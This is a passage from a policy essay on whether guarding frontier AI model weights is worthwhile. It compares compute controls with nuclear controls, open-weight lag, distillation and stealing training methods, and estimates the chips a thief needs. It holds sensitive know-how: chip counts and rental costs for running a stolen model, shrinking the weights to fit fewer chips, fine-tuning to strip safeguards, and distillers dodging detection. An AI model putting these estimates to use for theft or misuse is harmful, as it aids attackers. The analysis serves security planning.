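Models may also be using more compute because they are doing bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that a person charges more for a week's work than for an hour's, so it measures the cost of AI as a share of what a human would charge for the same task. According to the post, most progress in 2025 probably didn't raise that share, but its charts illustrate the idea with made-up data.

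A second post from Redwood Research estimates that when tasks are so long that a leading model completes them only half the time, the model's work costs roughly 3 percent of what human work would. The post adds that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. A job that costs $1,000 in human labor would therefore cost about $30 in computing. A thief with inefficient servers might pay $90, which is still far less than the cost of human labor.

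This is a strong reply to the claim that thieves can't afford inference, but it assumes there are chips to rent or buy. A state under export controls may have plenty of money and still be unable to get enough chips.

The cost of a given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes this point in reply to Ord. The burden he describes may not last, it argues, even though users have to pay for inference each time. How quickly costs fall is less certain:

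- Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks.
- *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* cites Epoch estimates ranging from tenfold a year for weaker models to a thousandfold a year for stronger ones. Its own data show much smaller declines for models with open licenses.
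- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also find rapid declines for a fixed benchmark score. They add that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

If prices fell tenfold a year, they would cancel Ord's hundredfold increase in two years. If they fell threefold a year, a rate chosen only for comparison, it would take a little over four. The smaller declines for open models may better indicate how fast a thief's costs would fall, because when a company cuts its prices to compete, someone running a stolen copy still needs as many chips as before.

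Some of the savings also come from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones, and these models don't make the stolen one cheaper to run. The thief could try to compress the stolen model or train a smaller model to imitate it, but that takes skill and more compute. The thief could also wait for someone to publish an equally good small model, but then there would have been little point in stealing the large one.

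The best models could become more expensive to use for a while. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that a compute shortage is likely if current trends continue, especially for the long tasks that agents do. It also predicts that smaller models will quickly catch up with today's best. Scarce compute would then give the most protection just after the theft, when the stolen model is most valuable.

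### A research group is not a business

A thief doesn't need to run a stolen model on a commercial scale to cause harm. An appendix to Ord's original essay gives a formula that helps show how much this matters:

Total compute ≈ ND + P + dNI

N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, and P the compute for later training. The model performs d tasks and uses I tokens on each. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10¹² for N, 10¹³ for D and 10³ for I. If we ignore P, theft saves D / (D + dI) of the total compute. The values of d below are invented.

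| Use of the stolen model | Share saved at 1,000 tokens per task | Share saved at 100,000 tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Small group, 1 million tasks | 99.99% | 99% |
| Large research program, 100 million tasks | 99% | 50% |
| Commercial service, 10 billion tasks | 50% | 1% |

A hundredfold increase in inference removes almost all of the commercial service's saving from theft but hardly changes the small group's. The large research program still avoids half of its total compute. The percentages also understate the value of theft to a thief who could never have trained the model.

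Ord's revised essay makes an exception for thieves who need only a few tasks done well, such as getting information for a chemical or biological weapon. They could use a huge amount of inference on each question, which might make even a weaker stolen model good enough. Heavier use of inference could therefore increase the danger from weapons advice while making it harder to run a large research program. Research also needs compute for experiments, which the formula leaves out.

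The same problem of scale limits the four properties of compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a model might take only a few dozen chips. They say it would be extremely difficult to find the computers running individual copies, such as copies of a stolen model. Training the model would take tens of thousands of chips in one place, which are easy to find, but a thief doesn't need to train it.

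### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Inspectors would have to track a huge number of AI chips because, unlike enriched uranium, they are ordinary commercial products. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports an estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on leading models. The 10,000 copies that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would need only 0.006 to 0.03 percent of that capacity, so a control system that tracked 99.9 percent of the chips could still miss enough to run them.

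Chips don't give off radiation, so customs officers can't detect them as they can nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues accept this but see other ways in which chips are easier to control. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were data-center AI chips, so governments could regulate those and leave nearly all other computing alone. Some steps in chipmaking also depend on a single company, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has at least six manufacturers.

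Stolen weights have no good nuclear equivalent. Someone with a bomb design still needs enriched uranium, and enrichment is the hardest part. Training is the step in AI most like enrichment, and someone who steals the weights doesn't have to do it. They need chips only to run the model. Sastry and colleagues therefore conclude that leaked weights threaten any system of compute controls, and they also call for strong cybersecurity. Hendrycks and colleagues support their case for chip controls with a correlation of over 95 percent between compute and performance on standard tests, but they measure the compute used to train a model, and a thief benefits from that compute without owning the chips.

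Inference is easier than training to spread across several sites, so Ord expects export controls, customer checks and data-center monitoring to become less effective as models rely more on inference. That shift makes a stolen model more expensive to run, but it may also make it harder to stop someone from running it.

### What has to be true

Scarce compute can make up for weaker security only if useful work with the stolen model takes more chips than the thief has and controls stop the thief from getting the rest, including by renting. Even excellent controls won't help if the thief already owns enough chips.

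Both conditions also have to last. Suppose a state has a tenth of the chips it needs for a useful research program. If better methods halve the requirement each year and controls keep the state's supply fixed, the state will have enough in about three years and four months. If its supply also doubles each year, it will have enough in about 20 months. These rates are invented, but they show that even controls that let some chips through could delay the program.

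## The case that guarding weights protects only a short lead

The arguments for SL5 and for relying on scarce compute both assume, perhaps wrongly, that a thief would otherwise go without an equally good model for a long time. If a rival can get an equivalent model in six months without stealing anything, even perfect security delays that rival by only six months. The harm added by the theft, H in the earlier formula, is then only the harm the thief can do with a six-month head start.

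A rival that doesn't steal the weights can download an open-weight model, train a model on a better model's answers, or learn the developer's methods and build its own.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

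The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found longer lags than Epoch did, using its own aggregate measure. In April it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model about six months older, National Law Review reports. Some of the difference may be because CAISI measured the lag of particular Chinese models, whereas Epoch averaged the lag of the best open model at each point in time.

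The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The Decoder reports that the lag was six to ten months at the start of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

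All these figures measure past lags. A blogger, yaroslavvb (2026), explains the problem in *How far behind is open-source AI?* using an index on which GLM-5.2 scored 51. A closed model, GPT-5.4, reached that score 3.4 months before GLM-5.2 did, but by the time GLM-5.2 reached it, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60. Someone deciding how well to guard Fable 5 needs to know how long open models will take to reach 60, and nobody can measure that until it happens.

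The lag also varies widely between tasks, even for a single model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a test of 41 known software flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20.

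K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this is evidence only about small, poorly defended targets. But anyone with enough chips can now download a model that sometimes breaks into such a network, and guarding Claude's weights won't change that. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, so a thief who stole one would mainly gain reliability in this kind of attack.

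Benchmarks may understate closed models' advantage over open ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) finds closed models more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. That difference would matter to a thief who wants an agent to work alone for days.

### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about doing it secretly with someone else's model.

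In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, they got around its ban on use from China through services that resell access. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 fake accounts.

The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) are much larger. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train its Qwen models. It also says Alibaba used Claude directly for AI research, including work on model architecture and on the environments in which models practice tasks. If so, a company without the weights can get some of the research help that a stolen model would provide, at least until Anthropic closes its accounts.

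These are one company's claims about its competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much Qwen improved. China's Commerce Ministry has said that such accusations have no factual or legal basis, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

Distillation is hard to prove, as the dispute over Kimi K3 shows. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had distilled Fable to make K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* also reports Greenblatt's finding that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, other researchers objected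 that the government had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

Greenblatt's finding suggests that K3 learned from text Claude had written, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or how Moonshot got it. The timing also makes the claim about Fable harder to believe. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop giving foreigners access without a license. Access returned on July 1, and K3 came out on July 16. Unless Moonshot used stolen American credentials, it had a few days in June and about two weeks in July to collect Fable's answers and train on them. That might be enough time for a last round of fine-tuning, but not much more. Older Claude models had been available for longer.

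Even successful distillation gives a rival less than theft would. The rival can train only on the answers it gets, and American developers make their public models refuse many hacking requests. That could be why K3 is much better at coding than at exploiting software, and The Decoder also suggests distillation as a possible explanation. A thief with the weights could remove the refusals and use all of the model's abilities. But Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distilled models gained dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the answers contained little about either subject, so refusals offer only partial protection.

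### Stealing the method instead

The third route is to steal what RAND calls algorithmic insights, which a thief can only partly work out from the weights. These include ways to train a model, improve it after the main training, and run it more efficiently.

A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't lock away a good idea that its engineers need for their jobs. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as attention, the mechanism at the core of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Outsiders can infer other ideas from the product. RAND gives the example of the reasoning model, which competitors could easily notice and reverse-engineer.

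RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights. The experts it consulted worried most about people, including employees who take bribes, job applicants working for a foreign government, and researchers who say too much at conferences. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or exposed passwords.

RAND proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each insight level adds further measures to those for weights at the same level.

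| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices, intrusion detection | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
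| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Encryption between compartments, shielded rooms, strict travel rules | Probably changes how the whole organization works |
| ISL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by those states | Nobody works in more than one top compartment, no remote work on insights, living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience, with no exceptions |

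Some of the experts questioned whether shielded rooms and similar measures were worth the money. The experts from intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential against states.

A company can choose different security levels for weights and insights, such as RAND's example of SL4 for weights with ISL2 for insights. A rival state might then find it much easier to steal the training method than the model. The thief would still need chips, data and engineers to build a working model, though they could apply the method to every model they build afterwards. A criminal gang therefore gains little from a training method unless it can sell the method to a state or company with a laboratory.

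DeepSeek shows how much good methods can achieve with a limited supply of chips. RAND reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, at least partly because of better algorithms. DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, but that excludes earlier experiments, and analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware.

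RAND doesn't say which insights a developer should protect or how strongly. It also declines to estimate the damage from any particular theft or to say whether spreading insights is good or bad for society. So a skeptic can cite RAND for the claim that methods leak more easily than weights, but not to show that guarding weights is a waste of money. The same facts could justify guarding the methods better, in addition to the weights.

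### Does danger come from the largest models?

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, give another reason to doubt the importance of the best models. They criticize American policy for assuming that the security risks of AI grow with the compute used to train language models. They argue that governments like this measure because chips can be counted, but that many dangerous systems need few chips.

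They point out that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on devices roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 chip. They also cite Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They note that Chinese companies trained two strong language models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that American export rules allowed at the time.

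Gupta and Reddie want governments to define AI weapons by what people intend to do with a system or what it can already do, and to test for that directly. Officials would set limits on chips only after seeing what hardware the dangerous tasks require.

Gupta and Reddie's evidence is good for recognizing targets, which a small specialized model can do well. Better security at Anthropic doesn't help a navy worried about Zhousidun. The evidence is much weaker for AI research and long hacking operations, because they don't give an example of a small model doing either. The two Chinese language models also don't show that a small group could build one, because permitted chips can add up to a lot of compute.

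### What a six-month lead could be worth

Even if a rival can catch up in six months, those months may matter far more once models speed up research. For example, suppose a rival is six months behind a developer that has just finished a new model. The table uses invented numbers to show where everyone is six months later. Progress is in months of research at today's normal speed, with the new model at zero.

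| Research speed for whoever has the model | Developer | Rival without theft | Rival who stole the model | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Doubled | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Doubled for the developer, 1.5 times normal for the thief | 12 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Without theft, a rival that is six months behind spends those months catching up. If research moves at its normal speed, stealing the model saves the rival six months of work. If research moves twice as fast, the theft is worth a year of work, or nine months if the rival has too few chips to get the full benefit.

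The gap in progress between two developers is the lag in months multiplied by the speed of research. If research ran at four times its normal speed, a rival who hadn't stolen the model and was still six months behind would be missing two years of progress at today's pace. Benchmark lags of four to eight months could therefore stay the same while the advantage they represent grows a lot.

The case leaves out several things that favor the skeptic. It assumes the thief can continue the research as well as the developer does, though the weights don't include all the know-how. It also assumes the rival gets no help from other models. If an open-weight model already let the rival work at 1.5 times normal speed, the rival would reach zero after four months and 3 after six. The theft would then be worth nine months of work instead of twelve. Finally, a stolen model goes out of date sooner when research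 is faster, so a thief who couldn't improve it would soon need to steal another.

In hacking, a lead of a few months can be valuable even if it doesn't compound. Anthropic has given selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model it kept out of general release, for defensive security work. They can find and fix flaws before an equally capable open model appears. A thief who gets the weights in the first week takes that time away. The skeptic is probably right that defenders can't count on much more than half a year, but that makes it more important to protect the time they have.

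### Models with no public equivalent

Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones compare models that evaluators can test, but a thief might prefer a model that its developer hasn't released. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models match it six months after that. Stealing it on the first day would give the thief a nine-month lead over open models.

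Distillation doesn't help a rival who can't query the model. Anthropic says all the distillation attacks it has found since February targeted publicly available models, and that it has seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. An outsider who wants what Mythos can do has to steal it, wait for an equivalent, or learn enough about Anthropic's methods to build one.

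This seems to me the strongest objection to the short-lead argument, because a developer might well keep its best research model to itself.

Someone who can already download a model nearly as good as Claude Opus gains little by stealing Opus, but may gain a lot by stealing a model that nobody outside the company has used.

### If China publishes less

The short-lead argument also depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. Most of the best open-weight models come from China, and on October 16, 2026 the Chinese government proposed restricting exports of AI technology. ChinaTalk (2026) describes a draft that would require a license to export the weights and private core technology of any model that meets one of three tests:

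- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. No released Chinese model is estimated to have reached that. The largest used about 2 × 10²⁵, partly because China has less compute than the United States.
- It has at least two trillion parameters (another word for weights). Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It is among the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialized abilities, usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

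The last test could cover very many models, because rankings differ and a model might qualify on a single measure. It is also closer than a compute limit to what Gupta and Reddie want, although usage and training efficiency are poor indicators of danger.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. It isn't clear whether publishing weights would count as exporting them. Exporters already have to register, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open releases.

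Some companies have already become more careful. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, called removing hacking material from the training data a good but imperfect compromise.

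Fewer open releases would probably make stolen weights more valuable, especially to criminals and to states without strong AI companies. Nobody can recall the models people have already downloaded, but those models will become outdated. If the best open model is six months behind closed models today and open models stopped improving while closed ones kept their current pace, the gap would grow to 18 months after a year. Stealing a closed model would then put a thief 18 months ahead of the best open model, instead of six.

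The effect on China's own government would be smaller, because it could presumably still use Alibaba's best model after Alibaba stopped publishing the weights. Its gain from stealing an American model would then depend on the gap between the two countries' best models, public or private. Alibaba would also have a new reason to protect its weights from theft, since people could no longer download them.

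Reducing only the hacking abilities of open models would have a narrower effect. It would make stolen weights more valuable to hackers but not necessarily to a rival laboratory, because an open model that is bad at writing exploits could still be good at AI research. Even for hackers the change might be temporary, since someone with the open model's weights, suitable data and enough compute could try to train those abilities back in.

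## How much compute a stolen model needs

A thief can use a stolen model for autonomous hacking with only a few servers. Using it to build a better model takes at least thousands of chips, because the agents have to test their ideas, and the tests can use much more compute than running the agents does. For a thief with few chips, B should therefore be higher for autonomous hacking than for AI research.

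OpenAI and Anthropic keep the sizes of their models secret, so a convenient stand-in for outside estimates is Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from November 2026. Mistral (2026) gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time. Each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts, but the others have to stay in memory because the next token may pass through them. A thief therefore needs enough memory for all 1.05 trillion parameters, though the chips only have to do arithmetic with 52 billion of them for each token.

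Large 4 is not one of the very best models. Gerke notes in *Large 4* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of it at programming. The model a thief would most like to steal may be several times larger than Large 4.

### The smallest useful cluster

If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights of Large 4 fill about 1,050 gigabytes (GB). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the weights need at least 14 of them. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so two servers would hold the model and leave about 230 GB for its working memory.

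The thief could also store each parameter in half a byte. That would shrink the weights to 525 GB, which fits in one server, but might make the model less accurate.

Nvidia's instructions for the previous model, Mistral Large 3, fit this arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, the model's 675 billion parameters take up 675 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* offers a half-byte version for the H100 and a one-byte version for a server of eight H200s, which have more memory. It recommends the one-byte version for fine-tuning, which a thief would probably want to do to remove the safeguards.

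Assuming a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the two servers, with 16 chips in total, cost $960 a day. Gerke reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, nearly 240 times as many, and those chips were of a newer type.

### From one copy to thousands of agents

Two servers can run far more than one agent. Once the weights are in memory, the same chips can work on many tasks together. The number of agents is roughly:

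Agents = (chips × operations per second × utilization) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per agent)

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition done per active parameter for every token. Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves on useful work.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | A round number |
| Speed of each chip | 10¹⁵ operations per second | About the rated speed of an H100 |
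| Utilization | 10% | Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory |
| Active parameters | 52 billion | Mistral's figure for Large 4 |
| Speed of each agent | 50 tokens per second | Nearly 40 words a second, far faster than a person types |

The cluster does 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, and each agent uses 5.2 × 10¹², so the cluster can run about 190,000 agents. (Gerke gave the preview version 49 billion active parameters, which would make it about 200,000.)

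An agent running on a leading model might need 100 times as much compute, for example if the model had ten times as many active parameters and wrote ten drafts for each one it kept. Ord's argument about heavy inference makes an increase of this size worth considering.

| Chips | Agents at the base estimate | Agents if each needs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 310 | 3 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 19 |
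| 1,000 | 19,000 | 190 |
| 10,000 | 190,000 | 1,900 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 million | 19,000 |

The 3 in the first row is possible only if the agents' extra compute comes from thinking for longer. A model with ten times as many parameters wouldn't fit on 16 chips, because it would need at least 132 at one byte per parameter.

### Is the estimate realistic?

The formula leaves out the working memory each agent needs to store what it has read and written so far. The size of this memory depends on the model's design and the length of the task. If each agent needs 5 GB, the 230 GB left on a pair of servers is enough for 46 agents instead of 310, and 10,000 chips divided into such pairs can run about 29,000 agents.

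The thief can run more agents per chip by spreading each copy of the weights over more chips. A group of 64 chips holding one copy has about 4,070 GB of memory left, enough for 814 agents, and 10,000 chips in such groups could run about 127,000. Serving a model this way requires good software and fast connections between servers, which a gang renting assorted machines may not have.

Mistral's prices give a rough check on this estimate. At the base estimate, one chip generates about 960 tokens per second, or 3.5 million an hour. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens of output, so the chip would earn about $7.30 an hour, nearly three times the assumed rent of $2.50. Mistral could cover the rent with about a third of that output, so if it isn't selling at a loss, 10,000 chips should be able to run at least about 65,000 agents. This minimum is uncertain because Mistral also charges for the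 text a model reads, which would let it break even with less output, and because running its own chips may cost Mistral more or less than renting them.

How fast a stolen model runs depends heavily on the type of chip. Particle News reports that Mistral and Nvidia claim Large 3 runs ten times as fast on Nvidia's newer GB200 system as on H200s. Both companies have products to sell, but even a smaller difference would matter to a thief who can get only older chips.

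Real research agents seem to cost much more than the base estimate implies. At Mistral's price, an agent writing 50 tokens per second costs about $0.38 an hour. In a small research project described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, which is $22.50 an hour, or about 60 times as much. Some of the difference may be the developer's profit margin or the cost of experiments, so each agent didn't necessarily use 60 times as many chips. Still, the difference suggests that the heavier-use column is closer to the truth for research on a leading model.

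The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents also rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $600 would rent ten chips for 24 hours. A state that wanted to give 500 researchers the same help would need about 5,000 chips, or fewer if OpenAI's figure includes a markup.

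### What known groups of agents would take

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests how many agents a serious operation might use. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating it for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, the attack involved about 1,200 agents between July 7 and 13, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software.

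Anthropic uses far more agents for its ordinary work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. That number will probably grow. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American developer, counting AI, will reach tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

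| Number of agents | Chips at the base estimate | Chips if each agent needs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (Hugging Face attack) | 62 | 6,200 |
| 30,000 (Anthropic, August 2026) | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 100,000 (Hyperdimensional's forecast) | 5,200 | 520,000 |

These figures are the number of chips needed to run that many copies of Large 4, or of something 100 times as demanding. They don't measure how many chips OpenAI and Anthropic actually used. The figure for the attack may also be too high, because the 1,200 agents may not all have been working at the same time.

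Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, that is about 4,000 tokens per decision. A model that reasons at length could write that much, but agents also spend time waiting for programs to finish, so 50 tokens per second may be too high an average. If so, a thief could run more agents than the formula suggests.

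Compute looks like a weak barrier to hacking. Renting 62 chips for the seven days of the Hugging Face attack would cost about $26,000 at the assumed rate, which a criminal gang could easily pay. Renting 6,200 chips would cost about $2.6 million, which only a rich gang or a state could pay, but a thief may not need 1,200 agents to break into one company.

### Experiments need more chips than agents

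A research program needs chips for experiments as well as for the agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the prospect of an AI system building its own successor depends on having enough compute.

Developers have used most of their research compute on experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs and the other 90 percent on experiments, which include any training that didn't directly shape the weights of a public product. They cite similar ratios for Chinese companies.

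A thief who wants to build the next model needs compute for a new final training run and new experiments. Suppose the final run takes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export rules, and that chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed in training. With 10,000 chips, the final run would take about nine and a half months. If the experiments needed nine times as much compute as the final run, the 2024 ratio at OpenAI, they would take another seven years.

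A thief would need less compute than that if they also stole the developer's research notes, which show which ideas failed. Better methods would also reduce the compute needed as the work went on. But the 10,000 chips that could run a huge number of AI hackers would be a very small cluster for building a new leading model.

The compute shortage is easier to see if the thief uses half of the 10,000-chip cluster to run agents and the other half to run experiments. At the base estimate, 5,000 chips can run 96,000 agents, or 960 if each agent needs 100 times as much compute.

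| Size of each trial run | Trial runs per year | Agents per trial run (96,000 agents) | Agents per trial run (960 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size (10²⁶ operations) | 0.6 | 150,000 | 1,500 |
| A hundredth | 63 | 1,500 | 15 |
| A thousandth | 630 | 150 | 1.5 |
| A millionth | 630,000 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |

If a trial must be at least a thousandth of full size to be informative, there are 150 agents for every trial the thief can run in a year. Most agents would have no trial to run that year, so the thief would do better to move chips from the agents to experiments. Even with only 960 agents, each could run only about one trial every 18 months. If trials a millionth of full size are informative enough, there are plenty for the agents to run, and compute for inference becomes a tighter limit than compute for trials.

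How much small experiments can reveal matters a great deal to a thief. Developers already run most of their tests on small models and extrapolate, though the results don't always carry over to large ones.

The split of compute between agents and experiments is also changing. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share. If it was 0.1 percent, it grew to 10 percent, which would still leave most of the compute for other work.

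### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A good researcher can choose experiments carefully and learn more from each one. If a stolen model does this well enough, a thief might get by with little experiment compute. Economists describe the trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

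F = [γKʳ + (1 − γ)Lʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

F is total research effort, K is the compute for experiments, and L is the labor of people and AI agents. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters compared with labor.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, a company minimizing its costs raises its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labor soon stops helping.

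The table shows how much a state's research effort grows if it already has some chips and researchers and steals a model that multiplies its research labor. Experiment compute stays the same, and γ is 0.5, an invented value.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
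| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Stealing the model would greatly increase the state's research output if σ is 2.58, but would at most double it if σ is 0.5. The state would also have to find chips to run the new agents. With a σ of 0.5, moving half the chips from experiments to the agents would leave the state with no gain, even with 100 times the labor, so it would do better to run fewer agents.

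### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to staff. They estimated σ at 2.58, based on how far the companies shifted towards compute in response. On that estimate, AI labor could replace a lot of compute.

A second version measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even though each operation became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that more researchers are useless without more experiments.

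The first version is based on the view that a given amount of compute is equally useful for research however large the best models are. The second is based on the view that researchers have to test ideas near the current frontier, so a fixed cluster can run fewer useful tests as models grow. The second seems more realistic for a thief who wants to overtake the leading developers, but the first may be good enough for one who only wants to make the stolen model cheaper to run.

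Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data cover 27 company-years. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that, for the same company and year, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two ratios differ by a factor of 27, though they probably measure different things.

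A wrong ratio would do little harm unless it changed over the years. In that case, both estimates could be off, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and see how much each team achieves, or ask managers what they could do with twice as much of either.

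A thief can also be short of compute and AI labor at the same time, because both come from the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, someone with a tenth of the developer's experiment compute and a tenth of its labor puts in a tenth of the effort, whatever σ is. Progress probably falls by less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The rate of progress therefore depends on effort F raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, a tenth of the effort would give about 32 percent of the progress from the same starting point. A thief with far fewer chips could still do a worthwhile amount of research, but would keep falling further behind the developer.

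### People and easy gains

Some research tasks still need people, and more copies of the model may not help with those. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another. In this account, better AI technology gets more research work out of each chip, which helps a thief who is short of chips. It also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, which helps a thief who is short of researchers. The paper deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which it acknowledges could hold progress back.

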